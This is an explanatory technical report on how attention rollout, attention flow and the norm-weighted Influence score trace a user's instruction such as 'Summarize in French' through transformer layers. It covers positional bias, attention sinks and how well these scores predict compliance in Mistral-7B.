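# Measuring how user instructions propagate through transformer layers

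## What it means for an instruction to influence a model's output

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A user's instruction can affect that text only through the vectors of numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, before it picks each token. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure how this effect moves through the layers, in order to explain why a model followed or ignored an instruction and to find where in the network the effect disappeared.

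A model given the prompt "Summarize in French" and a long English article may write a decent summary in English. Researchers call this failure language confusion, which *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) defines as a response in a language other than the one requested. In *Pay Attention to What Matters*, Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024) tested this prompt on two small open models, using web texts of various lengths as the article. Mistral-7B Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, answered in French 29.4% of the time, and Gemma 2 2B, which has 2 billion, did so 43.4% of the time. These rates may not hold for larger models.

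To find where the instruction lost its effect, one could measure how much attention the model gave to the word "French", whether the word changed the model's internal vectors, or whether it made French words more probable. These measurements can conflict, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### How a transformer carries an instruction

This report concerns decoder-only transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step how they work. The model first looks up a vector for each token of the prompt. This vector is the token's first hidden state, written $h_i^{0}$ for the token at position $i$. Each of the model's $L$ layers then adds another vector to it, and the running sum at a position is called the residual stream. The hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ is this sum after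 layer $\ell$.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For position $i$, a head compares a "query" vector computed there with a "key" vector from each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors $v_j$ (linear transformations of the hidden states at those positions) with these weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back into the residual stream. The feed-forward block takes the vector at one position and puts it through a linear map, a nonlinear function and another linear map. Modern models normalise the vector before each block, that is, rescale it to a standard size. With $N$ for normalisation and $r$ for the number of the head, the update for one layer is

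$$u_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{r}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{\ell,r}\, v_j^{\ell,r}\, W_O^{\ell,r}, \qquad v_j^{\ell,r} = N(h_j^{\ell-1})\,W_V^{\ell,r}$$

$$h_i^{\ell} = u_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}\big(N(u_i^{\ell})\big)$$

Only the double sum involves any position other than $i$. Attention is therefore the only way the word "French" can affect the vector at another position; the carried-over state, the normalisation and the feed-forward block all work on one position at a time. A feed-forward block can still turn a faint trace of "French" into a strong push towards French words, or cancel it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and report hints that some heads and feed-forward neurons do remove it. For simplicity, Silva and colleagues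 explain their method with a shorter update that keeps only the carried-over state and the attention sum. This shows how information moves between positions but leaves out how it is processed once it gets there.

Elhage and colleagues also distinguish between where a head gets information, which the attention weights determine, and what information it gets, which depends on the value and output matrices. So a head may put a weight of 0.9 on "French" and copy only the fact that the word has a capital letter.

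The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In Silva and colleagues' prompt the instruction comes first, so every token of the article can receive information from it, and the end of the prompt may receive "French" indirectly, through the article's tokens. Two layers are enough for an indirect route, and with dozens of layers and thousands of tokens the number of possible routes is enormous. If the user had put the instruction after the article, the article's hidden states would be identical with or without it.

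The output comes from the final position, the last token before the model writes. An unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the hidden state there into one score per vocabulary token, the logits, and a softmax turns these into probabilities:

$$p(\cdot \mid \text{prompt}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(N(h_n^{L})\,W_U\big)$$

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Each new token gets its own hidden states, and attention can bring information from the instruction directly into them.

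### Hidden states, probabilities and compliance

People use "the instruction influenced the model" for at least three different things. One is the change in a hidden state. If $P^{+}$ is the prompt with the instruction and $P$ a comparison prompt, the change at the final position after layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta h^{\ell} = h_n^{\ell}(P^{+}) - h_n^{\ell}(P)$$

where $n$ stands for the last position of whichever prompt the model is processing. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, compute this difference for requests with and without an added instruction and average it over many requests. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives the usual reason for measuring at the final position: its hidden state can take in the whole prompt, and no word of the response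 has yet affected it.

Influence can also mean the change in the output probabilities, $p(y \mid P^{+}) - p(y \mid P)$ for some token or text $y$. Finally, it can mean compliance, which is whether the output does what the instruction asked (here, whether the summary is in French).

An instruction can change a model's hidden state and greatly change its output probabilities without making the model comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has only two candidates for its first word, "The" and "Le". Without the instruction, their logits are 5 and 0, which gives "Le" a probability of 0.7%. The instruction raises the logit of "Le" to 4, which increases its probability fortyfold, to 27%. A model that always picks the most probable token still writes "The", and probably continues in English.

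The hidden state can also move a long way without even that much effect. Leaving the last normalisation aside, the instruction changes the gap between the two logits by

$$\Delta h^{L} \cdot (w_{\text{Le}} - w_{\text{The}})$$

where $w$ is a token's column in the unembedding matrix. Only the part of $\Delta h^{L}$ that lies along this one direction counts for the choice between the two words. The rest may encode that the user wants a summary, or a short reply, or even that the prompt mentions French, and a measure of the total length of $\Delta h^{L}$ lumps all of it together.

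*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) provides some evidence on where a model goes wrong when it answers in the wrong language. The study examined Llama3-8B with TunedLens, a tool that converts the hidden state at each layer into a ranking of next tokens. In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated the top ten whether or not the answer later came out in the right language. In the last few layers, tokens of the intended language overtook the English ones only in successful answers. The prompts were already in the target language and included no English request for another one, so the experiment locates a closely related failure and only suggests where a model might fail to follow "Summarize in French".

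Nie and colleagues also replaced the first wrong-language token in a response with the one that a multilingually tuned version of the same model produced. This raised the share of responses with every line in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%, averaged over fifteen languages. Compliance is a property of the whole text, but it can depend largely on the probabilities at one position. A small change in the logits where two candidate tokens are nearly tied may affect compliance more than a large change elsewhere.

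A wrong output does not show that the hidden states lacked the right information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes, small classifiers trained on hidden states, could recover the correct answer while the model was writing a wrong one. Likewise, a model told to summarise in French may write in English even though its hidden states still encode the word "French" in a form a probe could read.

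### The choice of comparison

All these measures of change need a second prompt, and the result depends on which one is used. If the second prompt is the article with no instruction, the difference mixes the effect of "summarize" with that of "in French", because both requests are missing. "Summarize in German" keeps the task and changes only the language. To help separate the effect of what the user meant from that of the particular words, the second prompt can be "Write a summary in French", which changes the wording but keeps the task and language.

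Compliance also needs a baseline, because a model can satisfy an instruction by accident. A model asked to rephrase a sentence, for example, may happen to use no commas. When Stolfo and colleagues left formatting instructions out of the prompt, the outputs of four open models of up to 9 billion parameters still satisfied them about 10% of the time, compared with 60% to 90% when the instructions were included. The accidental rate depends on the task. An instruction to summarize an article in French should almost never be satisfied by accident if the article is in English, but often would be if the article is in French. This also affects benchmark scores. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), the model Command R kept every line in the right language in 99.0% of responses when the prompt was in that language, and in 74.1% when an English prompt asked for another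 language. The 99.0% is weaker evidence that instructions work, because the model may have just followed the language of the prompt.

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, compare one instruction with another. They wrote pairs of prompts that match token for token except in the instruction. For example, both prompts list a glyph and a fruit, but one asks for the glyph and the other for the fruit. This matching let them copy hidden states from one run into the other at the same positions, in Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As a control, they copied the states of content tokens that were identical in both prompts, and the answer never changed. This result gives only weak reassurance because the content comes before the instruction in their published examples, so the causal mask makes its hidden states identical in the two runs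 and copying them cannot change the answer.

When Silva and colleagues wrote their instruction in capitals, Gemma 2 2B answered in French 40.8% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the ordinary version. Capitals change the tokens and therefore the hidden states, but compliance hardly changed. Part of any measured $\Delta h$ is bound to reflect differences in spelling and phrasing that have little effect on what the model does.

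Different comparisons can give different impressions of an instruction's influence, even for the same model and instruction. Stolfo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of final-position hidden states in Phi-3 for three sets of inputs: the same request with and without an instruction, different requests sharing an instruction, and different requests with no instruction. For an instruction to answer in Urdu, unrelated requests that shared it were more alike than the same request with and without it, which suggests that the model represents the instruction strongly. For an instruction to put the answer in quotation marks, the clear gap was between unrelated requests that shared it and unrelated requests with no instruction, and they conclude only that the model partly captures it. Any one of these comparisons alone would have distinguished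 the two cases less clearly.

An instruction's influence can also be averaged over many prompts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) estimates the change an instruction causes by averaging over 1,024 shared prompts, which removes much of what is specific to any one prompt. This is sensible for studying the instruction's general effect, but less helpful for explaining why a particular article came back in English, since the cause may be specific to that prompt.

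The comparison also applies to the output. Ferrando and colleagues recommend asking why the model produced one token rather than a specific alternative, because asking only why it produced that token mixes reasons of grammar with reasons of meaning. Here, one would ask why the model produced "The" rather than "Le".

### Other things called influence

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model's parameters, and therefore its outputs, would change if its developers added a given sequence to the training set. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, but warn that for neural networks its estimates match the effects of actual retraining poorly. Applied to the English summary, the method might identify training documents that made English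 the more likely continuation. A study of instructions instead varies the prompt and holds the training data fixed.

Layer-importance scores use the word differently again. *ShortGPT* (2024) defines the "Block Influence" of a layer as one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states entering and leaving it:

$$BI_{\ell} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,i}\left[\frac{h_i^{\ell-1} \cdot h_i^{\ell}}{\lVert h_i^{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_i^{\ell}\rVert}\right]$$

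where the average runs over texts $X$ and positions $i$. The purpose is to find layers that engineers can delete; as *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains the intuition, removing a layer whose output equals its input would make no difference. But the average ignores which tokens a layer has carried, and where. Suppose a layer's only act, in a prompt of 2,000 tokens, is to bring "French" to the final position, and that this lowers the cosine similarity there to 0.5. Its score on that prompt is 0.5 divided by 2,000, or 0.00025, and it looks like an excellent candidate for deletion.

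*LayerIF* (2025) combines the two ideas by restricting influence functions to the parameters of one layer at a time and adding up the positive scores over the training set. The sum measures each layer's sensitivity to training data, but still doesn't involve the tokens of a prompt. Silva and colleagues use "Influence", capitalized, for a different score, which follows attention weights through the layers and accounts for the lengths of the vectors.

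### What an explanation would have to deliver

Someone who asks why the summary came out in English wants a faithful explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's prediction, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would get better at judging when to trust the model, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

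Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judges cannot certify faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An evaluation should not rely on the correct answers either, since a method has to explain wrong outputs just as well as right ones. They also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some inputs, and it is more useful to ask for which models, tasks and inputs it is accurate enough.

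A faithful explanation of the English summary would trace the influence of "French" from the word's own position, through particular heads and perhaps through tokens of the article, to the point where English words remained more likely than French ones. It would also have to predict the effects of interventions: altering the step identified as the cause should produce a French summary, and an equally large change to a part identified as irrelevant should not. A heat map highlighting "French" could accompany a summary in either language, so it would not be enough, even though it would satisfy many readers.

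## Tracing instructions through attention weights: rollout and the Influence score

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to get about where an instruction goes, because the model computes them anyway. In the first layer they are easy to interpret. If a head at the final position gives "French" a weight of 0.3, 30% of the weight in its average goes to a vector that depends only on that word. From the second layer on, the hidden states mix information from several tokens, so attention to a token of the article may also bring in information from the instruction.

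When the instruction comes before the article, the raw weights mostly understate its influence. They leave out whatever part of the instruction reaches the final position through the article, but because of the causal mask, the instruction's own positions can hold only information from the instruction and any text before it. When the instruction follows the article, the hidden state at "French" can hold a good deal of the article, so the raw weights may also overstate the instruction's share.

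Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a small model. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights at the position where the model made its prediction. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

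### Attention rollout and attention flow

Their remedy is to follow the weights back to the input. Let $A^{\ell}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads, with one row for each position that gathers information. If we ignore the value matrices and the feed-forward block, and write $H^{\ell}$ for the matrix whose rows are the hidden states, a layer computes

$$H^{\ell} = H^{\ell-1} + A^{\ell}H^{\ell-1} = (\mathrm{Id} + A^{\ell})\,H^{\ell-1}$$

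where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $\mathrm{Id} + A^{\ell}$ sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema divide by 2 to turn the entries back into shares. Attention rollout is the product of these matrices through the layers:

$$R^{\ell} = \big(\tfrac12\mathrm{Id} + \tfrac12 A^{\ell}\big)\big(\tfrac12\mathrm{Id} + \tfrac12 A^{\ell-1}\big)\cdots\big(\tfrac12\mathrm{Id} + \tfrac12 A^{1}\big)$$

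The entry $R^{\ell}_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ in the hidden state at position $i$, and an instruction's score is the sum over its tokens. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each route from $j$ to $i$ and sums the results over all routes. Suppose a two-layer model has three positions: "French", one article token and the final position. In the first layer, the article token gives "French" a weight of 0.6, and the final position attends only to itself. In the second layer, the final position gives the article token a weight of 0.5 and itself the rest. Rollout halves the 0.6 and the 0.5 and multiplies them, so "French" gets a score of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 even though the final position never attends to it directly.

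Attention flow, the paper's other measure, treats the same halved weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. An algorithm finds the largest total flow between the final position and the input token. A single route carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so "French" gets 0.25 in the example instead of 0.075. Routes that share a pipe also share its capacity. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computation grows with $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. For 32 layers and 2,000 tokens, these differ by a factor of 128 million, which probably explains why work on long prompts uses rollout.

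On the verb task, rollout and flow both did much better than raw attention weights. In the last layer, their correlations with the word-replacement scores were 0.71 and 0.70, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Their correlations with input gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input vector) were 0.54 and 0.61, compared with 0.46 for raw attention. This result did not hold for DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. Its last-layer correlations with input gradients were between 0.09 and 0.14 for all three measures, so none was of much use.

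Both models were encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder the causal mask directs more attention to the first tokens, which biases both measures towards them. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, a 2026 paper, objects more generally that attention-based methods, including rollout, show only how a model routes information internally, not how a token affects the prediction.

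### The Influence score

Silva and colleagues object to the factor of one half because it weights each layer's attention update equally with the existing hidden state. They found that the hidden state vector is typically about 100 times longer than the update, so their score, Influence, weights the two by length.

Every instruction token starts with a score of 1 and every other token with 0:

$$I_i^{0} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if token } i \text{ belongs to the instruction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

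When the model adds vectors together, the score of the result is the average of their scores, weighted by their norms (lengths). Write $o_i^{\ell}$ for the vector that the attention block in layer $\ell$ adds at position $i$. Then

$$I_i^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert h_i^{\ell-1}\rVert\, I_i^{\ell-1} + \lVert o_i^{\ell}\rVert\, I(o_i^{\ell})}{\lVert h_i^{\ell-1}\rVert + \lVert o_i^{\ell}\rVert}$$

The update is itself a sum of contributions from earlier positions. After some simplifications, its score is the attention-weighted average of theirs:

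$$I(o_i^{\ell}) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{\ell}\, I_j^{\ell-1}$$

Dividing through by the length of the update gives the recurrence

$$I_i^{\ell} = \frac{r\,I_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{\ell}\, I_j^{\ell-1}}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert h_i^{\ell-1}\rVert}{\lVert o_i^{\ell}\rVert}$$

Here $r$ is the ratio of the two norms (no longer the head number), and it has a separate value for each position and layer. If $r$ is 1 everywhere, the recurrence is exactly attention rollout.

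To see how much $r$ matters, take a model with 32 layers and suppose that one instruction position keeps a score of 1 throughout. In every layer the final position gives it an attention weight of $a$ and gives itself the remaining $1-a$. The recurrence then closes the same fraction of the gap between the final position's score and 1 in each layer, namely $a/(1+r)$, so the score after the last layer is

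$$I_n^{32} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{a}{1+r}\right)^{32}$$

| Attention weight $a$ | Rollout ($r = 1$) | Influence ($r = 100$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.031 |

Halving the attention nearly halves Influence but lowers the rollout score by only a sixth, because that score is already close to its ceiling. Silva and colleagues found a worse problem in practice. When the instruction was at the start of the prompt, its rollout score rose as the text got longer, although one would expect a few words to matter less when the model has more to process. Influence fell. Experiments, rather than the derivation, are needed to determine whether Influence also predicts that a model will follow the instruction.

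### The simplifications behind the score

Silva and colleagues first write the attention update as a weighted sum of value vectors, then replace those vectors with the hidden states. A head that copies the meaning of "French" therefore raises the score as much as a head that gives the word the same weight but copies only its capitalization. The score still accounts for the length of the update through $r$, so a head that writes almost nothing adds little. But the attention weights alone determine how credit for the update is divided among positions. Other measures keep the value vectors but require somewhat more computation.

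Another assumption is that the feed-forward block and the normalisation leave the score unchanged. Neither can bring in information from another position, but a feed-forward block can amplify what is already there. If it turns a 1% trace of "French" into a strong push towards French words, the instruction's Influence is still 0.01. The feed-forward block also adds its own vector to the residual stream, which is not included in the weighting. The appendix instead describes each layer as if the block transformed the whole sum.

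The score also doesn't account for the direction of each contribution. It averages numbers that are never negative, so opposite contributions can't cancel. If an early head copies "French" to the final position, and a later head attends to the same word and writes the exact opposite, the hidden state is the same as if neither had written anything, but both heads raise the instruction's Influence.

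Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a closely related choice, the rule for setting the weight $\lambda$ that the attention update receives. They measured how strongly the tokens at each position affected the prediction in ten decoder models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, using gradients averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. They then multiplied attention matrices through the layers, as rollout does, under different rules for $\lambda$. They compared each resulting profile with the measured one by calculating the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that the scores would have to move to turn one profile into the other.

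With $\lambda$ fixed at one half, the mean distance was 0.60. With $\lambda$ equal to the update's norm divided by the sum of the two norms, which is the same form as Influence's $1/(1+r)$, it fell to 0.24. The best rule also took account of the length of the sum:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert h + o\rVert + \lVert o\rVert - \lVert h\rVert}{2\,\lVert h + o\rVert}$$

This brought the distance down to 0.10. If the update points the same way as the hidden state, the formula gives exactly $1/(1+r)$. If the two are at right angles and $r$ is 100, it gives about half that value, and if they are directly opposed, it gives zero. In the 32-layer example, if the two were at right angles in every layer, the score for $a = 0.2$ would fall from 0.061 to 0.032.

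These results are good evidence against the fixed half and somewhat weaker evidence against Influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues calculated the norms over the whole text, whereas Influence uses a separate ratio at each position. The attention matrices they used also took the value vectors into account for models with rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position. Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 use this encoding. The direction-sensitive rule did better in all five rotary models, with a mean distance of 0.11 compared with 0.36. The plain ratio of norms was closer in three of the five models with ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a penalty for distance from the attention scores. Even the better rule uses only total lengths, so the pair of opposing heads described above would barely affect its result.

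The last simplification looks the most reckless. When the sum rule is applied to the attention update, every position's contribution should carry a weight of $a_{ij}$ times the norm of its hidden state, and Silva and colleagues treat all these norms as equal. In real models the norms can differ by a factor of a thousand. But these differences never reach the heads, because the model normalises every hidden state first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formula that Llama models use:

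$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, and the result has length $\sqrt{d}$ whatever the length of $h$ (a learned scale, folded into the next weight matrix, changes this somewhat). Keeping the original norms would make Influence less accurate. If a head gave two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and the hidden state at one was 1,000 times longer, that position would receive 99.9% of the credit, although both entered the head at about the same size. The two positions differ in the vectors the value matrix produces from them, and for a few tokens in every prompt those vectors are very small.

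### Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token of the prompt. The same tokens often have massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates of the hidden state. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values above 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median was about 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in the hidden states of a short sentence were massive. These massive activations appeared abruptly in the second layer and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. From the third layer on, the tokens that carried them attracted most of the attention.

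Feed-forward blocks are the main source of massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the output of an early layer's block along the affected coordinates grows with the square of the input's component in one particular direction. Near the end of the network, another feed-forward block writes almost exactly the opposite values and cancels them. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the onset to a single coordinate of the input to one feed-forward block. Massive activations appear when that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, a May 2026 paper, reports that the affected tokens reach hundreds or even thousands of times the size of the others. This growth does not change their Influence, because the score passes through feed-forward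 blocks unchanged.

Normalisation produces a second problem. When a few coordinates dominate a hidden state, rescaling shrinks the others to almost nothing, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the resulting vector is nearly constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already shown that the massive values themselves hardly depend on the text. Setting these values to zero in LLaMA2-7B made its predictions collapse, but replacing them with their averages over 100 texts left its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) unchanged at 5.47 on Wikipedia articles. The values are therefore necessary for prediction but carry almost no information about the particular prompt. An instruction token that develops massive activations keeps a high Influence even though the vector that the attention heads receive from it hardly reflects the instruction.

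This can happen in ordinary instructions. Sun, Chen and colleagues list Mistral-7B among the models in which massive activations occur on punctuation and on words with little meaning, such as "of" and "from", as well as on the first token. In *House of Cards*, a 2024 study of the same phenomenon, the massive activations in Mistral-7B were on the first full stop when the prompt had no beginning-of-text marker, and on the marker when the prompt began with one. Without the marker, the full stop in "Summarize in French." could therefore absorb most of the attention.

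Attention to a sink may add almost nothing to a head's output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, published in 2024, found that the first token's value vector has a small norm. The study also trained models with an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero, so attention to it contributed nothing to the output. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and performance stayed about the same. But *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, points out that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions, so simply deleting the sinks won't fix the score.

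The Influence score depends heavily on whether the sink counts as part of the instruction. Suppose that $r$ is 100 and that, in each of 32 layers, the final position gives a weight of 0.5 to the beginning-of-text marker, 0.02 in total to the instruction's words and the rest to itself. The marker can attend only to itself, so its score never changes. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the instruction's words keep a score of 1. If the marker isn't counted as part of the instruction, the final score is about 0.006. If it is counted, $a$ is 0.52 and the final score is 0.15, which is 26 times as high before rounding, even though the marker may carry no information.

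The score can also be too low when an attention sink has a value vector near zero. If half of the attention goes to such a sink, the other half supplies nearly all of the update. The instruction's attention weight of 0.02 is then 4% of the effective attention, but the formula counts it as 2%.

### Why early positions score highly

Multiplying attention matrices is equivalent to a random walk back through the network. The walk starts at the final position after the last layer. At each layer it either stays where it is (the residual connection) or draws a new position according to the attention weights. A token's score is the probability that the walk ends at that token. Because of the causal mask, a draw can only lead to the same position or an earlier one, so a walk that reaches the first token stays there. The probability of a draw at each layer is $1/(1+r)$, so over 32 layers the walk averages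 16 draws for rollout and about 0.3 for Influence.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed the walk with no residual connections at all, so that it draws a new position in every layer. They proved that as the number of layers grows, the probability of ending on the first token approaches 1, whatever the text says. For any later token $j$ the probability after $t$ layers is at most

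$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon\big)^{t}$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The proof relies on the softmax, which never gives a permitted position a weight of exactly zero, so the walk always has some chance of reaching the first token.

Other attention patterns slow this down or change where the walk ends. If each position can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, the walk takes longer but still ends at the first. If the first $K$ tokens form a prefix that all positions can attend to, including one another, the walk ends somewhere in the prefix and every token there keeps a share. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against the drift. When the scores inside the softmax fall by $m$ for each token of distance, the most influential token after $t$ layers lies about

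$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

positions back. With $m = 0.1$ and 32 layers, that is some 300 tokens. More layers move the peak further back, and a steeper penalty moves it closer. Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to retrieve one of eight items, with the correct item equally likely to be anywhere, and the deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly under every encoding they tried.

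Trained language models don't collapse onto their first token in this way, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the difference to the residual connection. Under certain bounds on the weight matrices, the outcome depends on the sum of $\lambda$ over the layers. If the sum stays finite as the network gets deeper, later tokens keep some of their influence. If it grows without limit, all the influence shifts to the first token. Any constant $r$ eventually leads to collapse, but in a network of ordinary depth the collapse is nearly complete with $r = 1$ and very slight with $r = 100$. To test whether the balance between attention and residual connection affects influence, they multiplied every attention update in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. The measured influence shifted towards later or earlier tokens as predicted in all 24 comparisons, although mostly by less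 than predicted, and in four cases the shift was too small to be sure of its direction.

The size of the bias is easiest to see when attention is uniform, so that every position gives the same weight to itself and to everything before it. This is roughly how a network behaves before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived an exact formula for this case. Integrating it over the first part of the prompt gives the score of an instruction that occupies the first fraction $\varepsilon$ of a long text, with $\lambda = 1/(1+r)$ and 32 layers:

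$$S(\varepsilon) = \sum_{m=1}^{32}\binom{32}{m}\lambda^{m}(1-\lambda)^{32-m}\;\varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{(\ln 1/\varepsilon)^{k}}{k!}$$

Here $m$ is the number of draws the walk makes. The same approach gives the scores for an instruction at the end:

| Position of the instruction | Rollout ($r = 1$) | Influence ($r = 100$) |
|---|---|---|
| First 1% of the prompt | 0.998 | 0.0050 |
| First 0.5% (the article is twice as long) | 0.996 | 0.0027 |
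| Last 1%, without the final token | below 0.001 | 0.0023 |
| Last 1%, including the final token | below 0.001 | 0.73 |

In this calculation, no head distinguishes the instruction from the article. Rollout still assigns 99.8% of the final hidden state to the first 1% of the text, and any other words in the same position would get the same score. A high rollout score for "Summarize in French" at the start of a long prompt is therefore almost no evidence that the model has registered the request.

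Influence has much less of this bias. An instruction at the start gets about twice the score of one near the end, and the score falls as the article grows. But Influence strongly favours the final position. With $r$ at 100, the walk makes no draw 73% of the time, so Influence attributes almost three quarters of the final hidden state to the prompt's last token. In a chat prompt, that token is often a formatting marker that is the same in every conversation. If the last word of the instruction is the last token, its score is hundreds of times higher than it would be one position earlier.

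Attention in a trained model is far from uniform, and learned patterns can outweigh this baseline. Silva and colleagues saw rollout scores rise with the length of the text, whereas the scores in the table, which assume uniform attention, fall slightly. Chowdhury used gradients to compare a 24-layer Qwen2 model of half a billion parameters before and after training. Both versions were most sensitive to the beginning and the end of the text. The trained one also had sharp peaks, which appeared at the joins when Chowdhury joined unrelated 300-token excerpts. This suggests that training adds responses to content without removing the positional pattern.

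Researchers disagree about whether that pattern is inevitable. Chowdhury derives it from the causal mask and the residual connections alone. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, conclude that the mask can strengthen early positions and the residual connections can strengthen the last ones, but neither mechanism by itself forces a profile with two peaks. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example in which the middle token gets the largest share. Judging an instruction's score doesn't require resolving this disagreement, only knowing that position has a large effect in the models people use.

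Scores are therefore only comparable between instructions that occupy the same place in prompts of similar length. Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for how much of the text each position can attend to before applying their measures to a decoder. A simpler control is to replace the instruction with neutral words of the same length and compare the two scores. Silva and colleagues similarly compare an instruction in capitals with the same one in ordinary letters, taking the difference between the logarithms of the two Influence scores. Most of the positional effect cancels in that difference, which makes it easier to interpret than either score alone.

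## Correlation with behaviour: do higher scores go with followed instructions?

If Influence reflects how strongly an instruction affects the output, it should be higher when a model complies than when it doesn't. Silva and colleagues tested this on three tasks with Mistral-7B Instruct, and did the same for attention rollout and raw attention weights.

### Influence, rollout and raw attention on Mistral-7B

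The first task was "Summarize in French". Silva and colleagues sorted web texts by length into 500-token windows, picked 20 at random from each window and sampled ten summaries of each text. A summary counted as correct if it was in French.

The second was a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model answers a question about a fact hidden in a long text. The texts ran to 6,000 tokens, and the fact appeared at ten different depths. The paper gives the sample size as 200 texts, but also as 50 for each 500-token window, which would make 600. The tokens of interest are those of the hidden fact, so the task tests the influence of information rather than of an instruction.

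The third task used excerpts of up to 4,000 tokens from 300 books written between 1510 and 1699. The model had to return the title, the characters and other details in JSON. The tokens of interest were those in the sentence telling the model to follow a template exactly, and an output counted as correct if it kept to the format.

They then compared the score of these tokens at the last position with whether the output was correct. One of their two statistics was the ROC AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC is 0.5 if the score is unrelated to correctness, 1 if every correct output scores higher than every incorrect one, and 0 if every correct output scores lower.

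| Task | Measure | ROC AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French summary | Influence | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | Attention rollout | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| | Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Needle in a haystack | Influence | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| | Attention rollout | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| | Raw attention | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| JSON output | Influence | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| | Attention rollout | 0.31 | −0.29 |
| | Raw attention | 0.64 | 0.23 |

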